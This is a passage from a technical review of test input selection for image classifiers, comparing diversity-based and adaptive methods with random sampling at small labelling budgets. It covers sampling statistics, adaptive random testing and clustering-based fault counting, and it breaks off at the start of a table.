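# Diverse and adaptive test input selection for image classifiers, compared with random sampling at small labelling budgets

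## What is test input selection, and what does random sampling already achieve?

Test input selection means choosing which data to label when a tester wants to check a machine-learning model but doesn't have the budget to label everything. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 papers and found that 23 of them worked with images. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. The network's last layer outputs one number per class. These numbers lie between zero and one and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the prediction. An output of 0.97 for "cat" is decisive and an output of 0.35 for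 "cat" and 0.33 for "dog" is not, but either prediction can be wrong.

Checking whether a classifier's prediction is correct requires a label, the correct class of the image, which a person usually has to supply. Images are easy to collect, since any deployed camera or scanner produces them all day, but labels can take a lot of time or money to obtain. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) cites scientific work in which a single label takes expert researchers weeks in the laboratory. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), which presents a selection method for neural networks, adds cases where several experts must check each label, and tests on flight simulators or real hardware, where every run costs money even before anyone looks at the result.

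The tester has a pool of N unlabelled images and a budget of n labels, with n much smaller than N. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) states the assumption behind most of this work, that labels dominate the cost and the computing time spent choosing which images to label can be ignored. The experiments use small budgets. Zhang and colleagues tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried 100, 300 and 500. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on models that process program code, uses 200 as its main budget because earlier work had settled on that number.

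### Three goals that pull apart

*Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, surveys 90 papers (DNN stands for deep neural network). The 46 papers about finding wrongly classified inputs use 14 different names for that task. Despite the varied terminology, a tester who pays for labels has one of three goals.

A tester looking for faults wants to find as many of the classifier's failures as possible within the labelling budget. A misprediction is an image the classifier labels wrongly. A fault is a cause that several mispredictions share, so ten mispredictions may come from one fault.

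One goal is to estimate accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. The tester wants n images on which the classifier's accuracy is as close as possible to its accuracy on the whole pool.

To improve the model, the tester adds the n labelled images to the training data and trains the network further, aiming for the largest gain. Zhang and colleagues measure that gain only on the images left in the pool, because otherwise the retrained network would get credit for images it had just trained on.

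Hu and colleagues list a fourth goal, picking the best of several candidate models. That is largely accuracy estimation done several times over.

Selecting images to find faults conflicts with selecting them to estimate accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 17% of the pool wrong, and a selection method picks 100 images of which 60 are mispredicted. This is a very good result for fault finding, but the accuracy on those 100 images is 40%, while the classifier's accuracy on the pool is 83%. If the method selects at random with known probabilities, weighting the labelled images according to those probabilities can correct the estimate. This correction isn't possible if the method simply takes the 100 images that score highest on some measure. Kossen and colleagues make the same point about uncertainty. They note that images with the least decisive outputs tend to be harder than average, so testing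 on those images alone makes the classifier look worse than it is.

A selection method can therefore do much better than random sampling on one goal and much worse on another with the same images, so a claim that a method is "better than random" means little unless it specifies the goal.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two public image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits for training a network and another 10,000 for testing it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, from ten classes such as cats, dogs, airplanes and cars. Both collections are old and easy by current standards, but researchers still use them. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) uses both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a far larger collection of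 bigger images.

Researchers usually take the 10,000 labelled test images as the pool and hide the labels. The selection method picks n images, and the researchers uncover those n labels, score the result, and compare it with the true accuracy computed from the full set of labels. A tester in the field never has the true accuracy for comparison, which is one reason to want a method with predictable behaviour.

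The networks are small. The standard choices on MNIST are LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, from a family of early digit recognisers. The versions that Zhang and colleagues tested have 7,206, 77,998 and 89,698 adjustable parameters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a 12-layer convolutional network and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of several of these networks and the number of errors each makes in a pool of 10,000, calculated from that accuracy.

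| Benchmark | Network | Accuracy | Errors in 10,000 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 94.86% | 514 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 98.68% | 132 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,550 | Aghababaeyan and colleagues |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 1,215 | Aghababaeyan and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 82.93% | 1,707 | Aghababaeyan and colleagues |
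| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,400 | Aghababaeyan and colleagues |

LeNet-5 on MNIST appears twice, with 132 errors in one study and 1,215 in the other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately trained some of their networks slightly badly, to leave room for improvement in their retraining experiments. The same network and dataset can therefore give a pool where errors are rare or one where nearly one image in eight is misclassified, and random sampling performs very differently on the two.

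### Feature space

Many selection methods need to measure how similar two images are. Comparing pixels works poorly because shifting a handwritten 7 two pixels to the left changes a large share of its pixels, even though people would still see the same picture. Researchers therefore run each image through a neural network and record the numbers at one of its inner layers, which form the image's feature vector. These numbers are the image's coordinates in the feature space, where similar images lie close together.

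Aghababaeyan and colleagues, for example, use VGG-16, a network pre-trained on ImageNet's more than 14 million labelled images. They resize the small benchmark images to fit the network and copy the single channel of greyscale images into each colour channel. They then rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, so that a few features with a wide range don't dominate the rest.

VGG-16 is separate from the classifier under test, so the tester needs no access to the classifier's internals, which helps when a third party supplied it. But the classifier may treat two images quite differently even when VGG-16 gives them similar vectors. Some methods instead take their vectors from the layers of the classifier under test. Others use only its output probabilities, which give ten numbers per image when there are ten classes.

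Diversity-based selection chooses images that lie far apart in one of these spaces. Uncertainty-based selection chooses images for which the classifier's output probabilities least clearly favour one class, regardless of distance. Methods often combine the two.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers in this field call a method adaptive in two different senses, and a tester would organise the work differently for each.

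Test selection is adaptive in one sense when each choice depends on the images already chosen. *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (Gao et al., 2022) introduced a method of this kind, ATS, which favours candidates whose output probabilities differ from those of the images already in the set. ATS uses no labels, so the tester can select all n images first and send them out for labelling in one batch.

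In the other sense, each choice depends on the labels already seen. Kossen and colleagues draw an image, obtain its label, and retrain a second model, called a surrogate, on all the data labelled so far. The surrogate predicts where the classifier under test is likely to be wrong, and these predictions determine the probabilities for the next draw. This is slower to run because somebody has to supply labels during the procedure. If an agency returns labels in weekly batches, the method can adapt only once a week.

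A selection method that uses labels as they arrive has a chance to detect its mistakes. Suppose a classifier confidently misclassifies a whole group of images, such as sevens with a crossbar. A method that uses only output probabilities has no basis for selecting those images and cannot detect the omission. A method that uses labels may select a crossed seven early by chance and then search for others.

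Testers can also use labels to decide when to stop labelling, without changing the order of the images. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost c to each label and a value v to each discovered fault. It estimates from the labels so far how often a further label will reveal a fault, and stops when that rate falls below c/v. If a fault is worth 20 times the cost of a label, labelling stops when the estimated rate falls below one fault per 20 labels.

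### The mathematics of the baseline

In random sampling, the tester draws n images without replacement from the pool of N, each equally likely, and labels them. Let K be the number of mispredictions in the pool, p = K/N the classifier's error rate on the pool, and k the number of mispredictions among the n labelled images. The tester estimates the error rate as k/n and the accuracy as 1 − k/n.

Each of the K mispredictions has the same chance, n/N, of landing in the sample. The expected number found is therefore K × n/N, that is

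expected mispredictions found = np.

Dividing by n gives an estimate with expected value p. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many possible draws, for any classifier and any set of images. Unbiasedness does not require trusting a feature space or the classifier's output probabilities.

Any single draw can still miss. For one image picked at random, "wrong or not" is a variable with variance p(1−p). Averaging n of them divides the variance by n, as Zenan Li and colleagues set out for neural-network testing in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019). The square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth. Drawing without replacement from a finite pool shrinks it a little further:

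standard error = √( p(1−p)/n ) × √( (N−n)/(N−1) ).

The second factor is the finite-pool correction. It reaches zero when n = N, because labelling the whole pool leaves nothing to estimate. It hardly matters at small budgets. With N = 10,000, it equals 0.995 for 100 labels and 0.975 for 500. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) also found no marked advantage in practice from drawing without replacement when they compared eight sampling techniques in *DeepSample*.

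The correction applies only when the tester wants to know the accuracy on the pool itself. An estimate of accuracy on future images of the same kind should leave it out, because the pool is only a sample of such images. Even with all 10,000 labels, a measured accuracy of 83% has a standard error of about 0.4 points as an estimate of accuracy on future images.

The 12-layer CIFAR-10 network makes 1,707 errors in the pool, so p is about 17%. With 100 labels, the first factor is √(0.1707 × 0.8293 / 100), or 3.76 percentage points, and the correction lowers the standard error to 3.74 points. The expected number of mispredictions is 17. With 500 labels, the standard error drops to 1.6 points and the expected number of mispredictions rises to 85. The LeNet-5 model used by Zhang and colleagues makes 132 errors, so p is 1.32%. With 100 labels, its standard error is only 1.1 points, but the expected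 number of mispredictions is 1.3, and in 26% of draws the tester finds none.

| Labels | CIFAR-10, 17% error: standard error | CIFAR-10: expected mispredictions | MNIST, 1.32% error: standard error | MNIST: expected mispredictions | MNIST: chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 points | 8.5 | 1.6 points | 0.7 | 51% |
| 100 | 3.7 points | 17.1 | 1.1 points | 1.3 | 26% |
| 200 | 2.6 points | 34.1 | 0.8 points | 2.6 | 7% |
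| 500 | 1.6 points | 85.4 | 0.5 points | 6.6 | 0.1% |

Roughly 19 random samples in 20 give an accuracy within two standard errors of the true value. With a standard error of 3.7 points, a tester with 100 CIFAR-10 labels will therefore report an accuracy between about 76% and 90% that often. This is enough to tell a decent classifier from a poor one, but not to reliably separate the 12-layer network at 82.93% from ResNet20 at 86%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many, and reducing it to one point on CIFAR-10 would take some 1,240. Because p(1−p) is never larger than a quarter, 100 random labels from any pool, for any classifier, have a standard error of at most five points.

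In the MNIST column, the standard error of 1.1 points is small in absolute terms but nearly as large as the error rate itself, which is only 1.32%. The tester will find no mispredictions in 26% of draws, one in 36%, two in 24%, and three or more in about one draw in seven, and will report an accuracy of 100%, 99%, 98% or lower accordingly. The common answers are all close to the true accuracy of 98.68%, but none would let the tester say whether a new version of the network had halved its errors. Kossen and colleagues start from this weakness of uniform sampling, which is right on average but can give an estimate well away from the true value in any particular run when n is far below N.

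The formulas agree with published experiments. Guerriero and colleagues drew 200 random labels, 30 times over, for each of three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. They had trained these networks on fewer images than usual to leave large pools for sampling, and the average error rates were 7.2% on MNIST and 28.1% on CIFAR-10. The formula np predicts 14.4 mispredictions on MNIST and 56.3 on CIFAR-10, and they found 14.6 and 57.3. Increasing the number of labels from 50 to 800 raised the MNIST count from 3.8 to 58.6. For accuracy estimation, random sampling was the steadiest of the eight techniques. On all nine image classifiers in the study, its error was lower at the largest budget than at any smaller one, which was not true of several more sophisticated techniques.

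Zhang and colleagues report similar but noisier evidence. Over their 22 classification settings, which include text and Android apps as well as digits, random selection had the lowest average error in estimating accuracy of all 15 methods, at 1.97 points. On the accurate LeNet-5 it found 1.0 mispredictions on average over the four budgets, where np gives about 1.65. Their average counts for the LeNets are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests a single draw at each budget. If so, random selection found four mispredictions in total where between six and seven were expected, and chance could easily explain the gap. Any single entry for random sampling in a table of this kind could then be far from its expected value.

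Random sampling is hard to beat for estimating accuracy. It is unbiased, so another method can do better only by reducing the variance without introducing bias. Random sampling is less effective for finding failures. On average, it needs 1/p labels to find each misprediction, where p is the misprediction rate. That is about 6 labels on the CIFAR-10 network and about 76 on the accurate LeNet-5. Collecting 50 mispredictions from that LeNet-5 would take some 3,800 labels, more than a third of the pool. With a budget of 100 labels, a perfect selector would choose only mispredictions in either pool, finding roughly 6 times as many as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and 76 times as many on MNIST.

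## Where did the idea of spreading tests apart come from, and did it beat random testing?

The idea of spreading test inputs apart comes from testing ordinary programs. The counterpart of random sampling there is random testing, which runs a program on inputs drawn at random from everything it accepts. An input fails if the program produces the wrong output for it. The failure rate θ is the share of possible inputs that fail, and it corresponds to a classifier's error rate p.

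Several researchers noticed that failing inputs tend to lie next to one another, and *Adaptive Random Testing: the ART of Test Case Diversity* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) collects the evidence. In 1993 Bishop examined faults in control functions for nuclear reactors and found that virtually every one caused failures in a single connected region of the input space. Ammann and Knight had seen the same thing in a small sample of numerical programs in 1988.

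Suppose a program takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 10 and should check whether x + y > 4, but the programmer typed x + y > 3. Every input whose sum is above 3 and at most 4 fails. These inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the input space. Other faults produce compact blocks of failing inputs, and a few produce isolated points. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an error that matters only when both inputs are multiples of 4, which produces isolated points.

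If failures cluster, so do passes, and an input very close to one that has already passed will probably pass too. Testing farther away should therefore be more likely to find a failure. This reasoning doesn't hold when failures are isolated points, because nearly all the neighbours of a failing input pass.

### The algorithm

Adaptive random testing puts this into practice. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the standard version, which uses a fixed-size candidate set:

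1. Run the program on one random input.
2. If it passes, draw k new candidates at random.
3. For each candidate, compute the distance to every test already run and keep the smallest of these distances.
4. Run the candidate whose smallest distance is largest, and discard the others.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a test fails.

Take the faulty program above, with k = 3. Two tests, (2.2, 2.2) and (8, 7), have passed, and the tester draws three candidates.

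| Candidate | Distance to (2.2, 2.2) | Distance to (8, 7) | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 2.1) | 0.14 | 7.67 | 0.14 |
| (7, 6) | 6.12 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 3.4) | 2.08 | 8.32 | 2.08 |

The tester runs (0.5, 3.4), which fails because its sum is 3.9, exposing the fault. The other two candidates would have passed. The example uses numbers chosen to make the method work, and in a real round the farthest candidate usually passes too.

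Chen, Leung and Mak tried values of k, the number of candidates, from 2 to 100. More candidates generally helped, but the gain was small beyond 10, which became the usual choice.

### The F-measure and the first results

They scored the method by the F-measure, the expected number of tests needed to reach the first failure. For random testing with replacement, each test fails with probability θ regardless of what came before. The first failure therefore comes at test i with probability (1 − θ)^(i−1) × θ, and the average works out to

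F = 1/θ.

At a failure rate of 1%, random testing takes an average of 100 tests to find the first failure. Chen, Kuo and Merkel showed in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that this count follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is almost as large as its mean, so one run is very weak evidence. Estimating the average to within 5%, with 95% confidence, takes about (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 1,540 runs. Chen, Leung and Mak made 3,000 runs for each program.

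Adaptive random testing was compared with random testing on 12 published numerical programs of 30 to 200 statements, with planted errors that gave failure rates between 0.03% and 0.18%. It needed fewer tests on all 12, and 34% to 52% fewer on nine of them. On `airy`, for example, it took 799 tests on average instead of 1,381. The reduction was 11% on `gammq` and under 2% on `golden` and `sncndn`, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

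Later results vary much more. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covers 140 papers and lists an experiment by Walkinshaw and Fraser on eight units of real Java libraries. Adaptive random testing saved 9% on one unit and changed the result by about 2% or less, in either direction, on the other seven.

### Why spreading can at most halve the work

Many variants of the method appeared, and their best savings were all near 50%. Chen and Merkel (2008) explained why in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*. They imagined a tester who knows more than any real one does. This tester knows that the failing inputs form one connected region and knows its size, shape and orientation, but not its location. Every location is equally likely.

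A simplified version of the argument ignores the edges of the input space. One test lands inside the failing region for a share θ of the possible locations. So i tests can deal with at most a share iθ of them, and they achieve this only if no two tests deal with the same location, which a regular grid ensures. The chance that the first i tests all pass is therefore at least 1 − iθ. Summing these chances from i = 0 until they reach zero gives

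F ≥ (1/θ + 1)/2,

or about half of what random testing needs. The bound also holds for several connected regions. It is an average over locations, so the method can beat it on a single program whose failures happen to lie where the method looks early. That may be why one of the 12 programs showed a saving of 52%.

Under the same assumptions, each test fails with probability θ wherever it is placed, so a tester with a budget of n labels finds nθ failures on average, however far apart the tests are. Spreading the tests out makes finding at least one failure more likely, but doesn't raise the expected number of failures.

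The accurate LeNet-5 on MNIST has an error rate of 1.32%. If the assumptions held for its pool, labelling 50 perfectly spread inputs would find at least one misprediction 66% of the time, compared with 49% for random sampling. On the CIFAR-10 network, which has a 17% error rate, the best possible spread would find the first misprediction after 3.4 labels on average instead of 5.9, which hardly matters with a budget of 100 labels.

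Chen, Kuo and colleagues concluded that any larger gain has to come from information about where the failures are. A classifier's output probabilities provide some of that information, and an ordinary program has no equivalent to them.

### The 2011 critique

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing: An illusion of effectiveness?*, ran the largest experiment on the method up to then, with 3,727 mutants (copies of a program with a small deliberate change) and nearly ten trillion tests. They concluded that the method was of little use in most situations.

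Their main objection was the amount of computation the distances require. Each new test requires comparing k candidates with every earlier test, so ρ tests take kρ(ρ−1)/2 distance computations. On one mutant of a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths, θ was 0.00151%. Random testing exposed the fault in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes. The number of tests the two methods needed did not differ significantly.

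Even if the method had halved the number of tests, it would have taken longer than random testing. Random testing needs about 66,000 tests at that failure rate. Halving this saves 33,000 runs but requires about 5.5 billion distance computations, or 165,000 for each run saved. The method would be faster only if running the program took more than 165,000 times as long as computing one distance.

This objection is strong for a small, fast program but weak for images that a person has to label. Choosing 200 images with k = 10 takes 199,000 distance computations, which a laptop finishes in seconds, far less time than a person needs to label the images.

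Arcuri and Briand also objected that earlier studies had used unrealistically high failure rates, which make faults easy to find by any method. The survey by Huang and colleagues supports this objection, since more than half of the 70 papers that simulated failures used no rate below 0.05%, and only one went down to 0.001%. High failure rates are realistic for image classifiers, which, unlike finished software, normally have error rates of 1% to 17%. But Arcuri and Briand proved that the advantage of spreading tests apart over random testing shrinks as the failure rate θ rises.

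They also considered a tester who runs a small, fixed number of tests, which is closest to having a labelling budget. The method found a failure slightly more often than random testing. The bound above predicts a small gain when nθ is far below 1, because random tests then rarely land in the same failing region, so spreading them apart prevents little duplication.

High dimension is a separate problem, which Huang and colleagues list among the method's main weaknesses. The algorithm tends to choose inputs near the boundary of the input space, because no earlier tests lie beyond the boundary to push candidates away. The share of a unit cube within 0.05 of its boundary is 19% in two dimensions, 65% in ten and over 99.99% in 100. Researchers have reduced the effect without removing it, and Huang and colleagues doubt that any method will work equally well in all dimensions. Of the 73 simulation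 studies on numerical inputs in their survey, 96% included two dimensions and none went above 15. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and feature vectors typically have hundreds of entries or more.

### The replies

Bertrand Meyer, whose group builds the testing tool AutoTest, replied within weeks in *Testing insights* (2011). He rejected conclusions drawn from artificially planted faults and argued that only mistakes made by real programmers count as evidence. His objection applies equally to the 2004 experiment that made the method well known. By the end of 2017, according to Huang and colleagues, more than 55 studies had used artificial faults and only 12 had used real ones.

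Ciupa and colleagues, from Meyer's own group, ran one of the studies with real faults, using eight classes from a library for the Eiffel programming language. Their version needed 21% to 94% fewer tests than random testing, but it took longer to reach the first failure on six of the eight classes, and about 11 times as long on one of them. The results confirmed both the saving in tests and Arcuri and Briand's complaint about time.

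Other variants reduced the computation spent on distances. One stores past tests in a KD-tree, a data structure that lets the search for the nearest test skip most of them, although in the worst case it still visits them all. *VPP-ART* (2021) uses vantage point partitioning, which groups past tests by their distance from chosen reference tests. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) uses an approximate nearest neighbour instead of the exact one.

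*Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2025) treats each input as a string and replaces pairwise distances with a single tally of how often each short sequence of characters has occurred in past tests. A candidate's score is the entropy of the tally after adding that candidate, which is high when many different sequences occur about equally often. Scoring a candidate therefore takes the same time after 10,000 tests as after ten. In the triangle example, the break-even point falls from 165,000 times the time needed to compute a distance to about ten times the time needed to compute an entropy.

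In simulations on a mutated palindrome checker with rare failures, the method needed roughly a tenth as many tests as random testing. This saving is well beyond Chen and Merkel's limit, so the entropy score presumably favoured the failing strings as well as spreading the tests. On six web applications, where a test takes seconds, the method reached four times as many distinct coverage targets as random testing. However, coverage only counts the parts of a program that the tests exercise, so reaching more of them is weaker evidence than finding more faults.

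### From numbers to images

To apply the method to an image classifier, a tester draws candidates from a pool and needs a way to measure the distance between images. Chen, Kuo and colleagues say that inputs close together under this measure should be likely to fail together. Otherwise, the algorithm is just a slower form of random testing. Euclidean distance works for numerical programs because nearby numbers usually lead to similar computations. Versions for deep learning mostly compare images by their feature vectors, typically from VGG-16.

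ARTDL, the early version for neural networks, computes the distance from each candidate image to every image already chosen. To reduce this computation, *A lightweight adaptive random testing method for deep learning systems* (Mao, Song and Chen, 2023) first sorts the images into clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and then compares each candidate only with chosen images in its own cluster. On two deep learning systems, this method needed considerably less computation to find failures, and it was also better at finding them than ARTDL under most of the similarity measures tested. These results don't show whether the method beats random sampling, or how much spreading the tests apart helps.

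In *Adaptive Random Testing of Deep Learning Systems Using Image Hashing* (2025), Yi, Cui and colleagues replaced the VGG-16 vectors with image hashes, short strings of bits computed directly from each picture. Perceptual hashing, also used to find duplicate photos, worked best of the three kinds they tested. They report very good fault detection on most datasets and models, and much better efficiency than existing approaches.

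Both papers address the computing cost, which is small compared with the price of human labels. A tester who pays for labels needs to know whether the selected images reveal more faults than randomly sampled ones.

Chen and Merkel's bound doesn't settle that, because a pool of images is not spread evenly over feature space. Random sampling picks mostly from the crowded regions, while a method that maximises distance picks disproportionately from the sparse ones. If 5% of the images lie in sparse outer regions and a spread-out selection takes 40% of its images from there, it can find several times as many mispredictions as random sampling when most of them are odd-looking images in those regions. It will find fewer if most are in a crowded area where fours and nines overlap.

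ATS uses a similar farthest-candidate rule. PACE, a method for estimating accuracy, uses adaptive random testing to choose among images that fit into no cluster.

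## What counts as a fault, and how are methods scored against random sampling?

Whether diverse selection beats random sampling depends partly on what researchers count. The simplest choice is to count mispredictions. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) found no statistically significant link between the diversity of a set of images and its misprediction rate. They suspected that redundant errors were hiding a link, so they counted faults instead.

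In ordinary software, fifty failures caused by one bad line of code leave the programmer only one thing to fix. In the DeepGD paper, Aghababaeyan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two sets of ten images. The classifier gets seven images wrong in the first set, but several of these are near copies of each other. It gets four wrong in the second set, each for a different reason. They argue that the second set is the better test.

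Counting mispredictions still has advantages, since it needs only labels and gives more weight to causes that produce more errors. A fault that causes 200 errors in the pool will probably trouble users more than one that causes three, but each adds one to a count of faults. Distinct causes are more useful to a tester who wants to repair the classifier, while mispredictions are more useful for measuring how often it fails. Zhang and colleagues report both counts, but they formally define the goal as finding the images on which the classifier's accuracy is lowest, which rewards only mispredictions.

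### Fault types

A fault type pairs the true class with the predicted class. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, take the idea from Gao and colleagues, who developed ATS. A 7 misclassified as a 1 has the type 7→1. The reverse error, 1→7, is a separate type, so ten classes give 10 × 9 = 90 possible types.

Two research groups with the same labels will always count the same number of types, but types correspond only roughly to causes. A classifier might call some cats dogs because the photo is dark and others because the animal is curled up. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a network that classifies gaze direction. Errors with different predicted classes sometimes had the same cause, while two groups of images wrongly labelled "TopCenter" had different causes. In one group, the gaze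 angle was close to the threshold between classes. In the other, the eye looked at the middle centre, which the defined classes did not properly cover.

The limit of 90 types also makes methods look alike at large budgets, because none can score higher however many errors it finds.

### Clusters of mispredicted images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate faults by grouping similar errors:

1. Run the classifier on the training images and the pool, and keep every misprediction.
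2. Pass these images through VGG-16, take 512 features for each, and add two more: the true class and the predicted class.
3. Compress the 514 features into fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as noise.
5. Count each cluster as one fault and discard the noise.

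The training errors are included to make the clusters better defined. The undertrained LeNet-5 has 8,055 training errors and 1,215 errors in the pool, so training images largely determine its clusters.

| Network | Mispredictions in the pool | Discarded as noise | Clusters | Remaining mispredictions per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1,215 | 58 | 85 | 13.6 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 1,542 | 72 | 137 | 10.7 |
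| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1,707 | 56 | 187 | 8.8 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 | 7.4 |

Both CIFAR-10 networks have about twice as many clusters as there are possible fault types, so the clustering must split some types into several faults.

The number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several configurations and kept those that scored best on two standard measures of clustering quality, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher for dense, well-separated groups. The chosen clusterings scored between 0.53 and 0.75. They also found, from plots of the features, that most clusters had a consistent pattern. Neither the scores nor the plots show that the images in a cluster fail for the same reason.

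Discarding noise removes 3% to 6% of the pool's mispredictions on these four networks. An error that resembles no other may well have its own cause, and a method that looks for unusual images could find it and get no credit. The procedure is still used, for example in *CAFD* (2026), which presents a fault detection method based on vision-language models.

### The fault detection rate

To compare methods across budgets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues divide the number of faults found by the largest number that the method could have found:

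fault detection rate = faults found / min(n, F),

where n is the labelling budget and F is the number of faults known in the pool. Suppose a tester labels 100 images from the CIFAR-10 pool of the 12-layer network, which has 187 faults. If 60 of the images are mispredictions and they fall into 45 clusters, the rate is 45/min(100, 187), or 45%. Only a selection of 100 mispredictions from 100 different clusters would score 100%. A tester in the field can't calculate the rate, because F requires labels for the whole pool.

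The rate can fall while the number of faults found rises. If the same tester labels 200 images and finds 75 faults, the rate is 75/187, or 40%. Beyond 187 labels the denominator stays fixed, so finding more faults always raises the rate. A change in the rate between two budgets is therefore hard to interpret without the number of faults found.

Random sampling has a predictable score here too. It misses a cluster of m images with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^m, so

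expected faults found ≈ the sum over all clusters of 1 − (1 − n/N)^m.

If every cluster of the 12-layer network had the average 8.8 images, labelling 100 random images would reveal 15.9 faults on average. Unequal cluster sizes lower this figure, and ten random draws by Aghababaeyan and colleagues averaged about 14. The expected number of mispredictions among 100 random images is 17, so few of them repeat a fault already found. Counting faults instead of mispredictions therefore hardly changes the score of random sampling at this budget, but it can greatly lower the score of a method that collects many errors of one kind.

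The formula also shows that random sampling tends to find large faults first. With 100 labels, it has about a 39% chance of finding a fault that affects 50 images in the pool and a 3% chance of finding one that affects three.

Scores with the same name are not always comparable. Rahman and Eisty apply the formula to images of digits and clothing that they altered to fool the classifier. In one of their settings, random selection scores 1.058. The rate can't exceed 1 when each image reveals at most one fault, so their calculation must differ from the definition.

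### Do clusters correspond to causes?

If the images in a cluster share a cause, training the network on some of them should fix the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters of each CIFAR-10 network. They added 85% of each cluster's images to the original training set, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 15%, repeating this five times with different splits. Accuracy on these images was zero before retraining, since every image in a cluster is a misprediction.

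After retraining, the 12-layer network classified 67% of the held-out images from the same cluster correctly, compared with 28% of the images in other clusters. ResNet20 reached 69% and 30%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the check with a different procedure, which uses ResNet-50 features and the DBSCAN clustering algorithm. They picked three MNIST clusters at random. On average, retraining on one of them raised accuracy by 67% on that cluster and by 21% on the others.

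The retraining check shows that the clusters are clearly more than arbitrary groups, but it is weaker evidence that the number of clusters is the number of faults. Images in a cluster resemble one another and mostly have the same true class, since the procedure of Aghababaeyan and colleagues uses that class as a feature. Training on some of them would probably help with the rest even if they had no common cause beyond their resemblance. The check also can't detect a fault that the algorithm has split in two. Retraining on one half would fix the other half too, but that gain would disappear in an average over more than a hundred other clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tested only the largest clusters, and the small ones may make up most of the count.

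Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that the gains of 21% to 30% on other clusters occur because fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. Some of the gain may come from further training alone, and retraining with no cluster images added would show how much.

A stricter test compares clusters with causes known in advance. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) reports how many known failure scenarios the clusters covered in six case studies, none of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10. With the same heatmap-based features and UMAP, DBSCAN covered 77% of the scenarios on average, HDBSCAN 38% and K-means 4%. HDBSCAN may not do as badly on VGG-16 features, but these differences are a reason not to compare fault counts between Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who use HDBSCAN, and Zhang and colleagues, who use DBSCAN.

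### Selecting and counting with the same features

DeepGD chooses images that are uncertain and also far apart in the VGG-16 feature space. Its evaluation counts faults as clusters of mispredictions in a space built mostly from the same VGG-16 features. Mispredictions that lie far apart tend to fall into different clusters, so DeepGD might score well even if the clusters were unrelated to what caused the mispredictions.

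Aghababaeyan and colleagues had considered a version of this problem in 2021. They clustered the whole pool, including the correctly classified images, and drew 60 random samples at each of four sizes from 100 to 400. For each sample, they counted how many of these clusters it reached and how many faults it found. If spreading over the feature space automatically produced faults, the two counts would rise together. The rank correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17 across the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks, and none was both positive and statistically significant.

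This is some evidence against the objection but doesn't settle it. With 60 samples, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the experiment could easily miss a weaker one. The samples were also random, while DeepGD searches for sets that are unusually spread out and consist largely of mispredictions, where the overlap between selecting and counting matters most.

Counting DeepGD's faults with an unrelated feature extractor would be a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues count faults with ResNet-50, but they test only geometric diversity, the measure of spread that DeepGD uses, and not DeepGD itself. The objection matters most for DeepGD's narrow lead over methods that use only output probabilities, because those methods do not benefit from VGG-16. It is much less likely to explain the wide gap between all of these methods and random sampling.

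### The design of the study by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues compare 15 methods, which they call metrics and sort into six types. They score the same methods on all three goals, so their results come up repeatedly below.

| Type | Methods | Images chosen |
|---|---|---|
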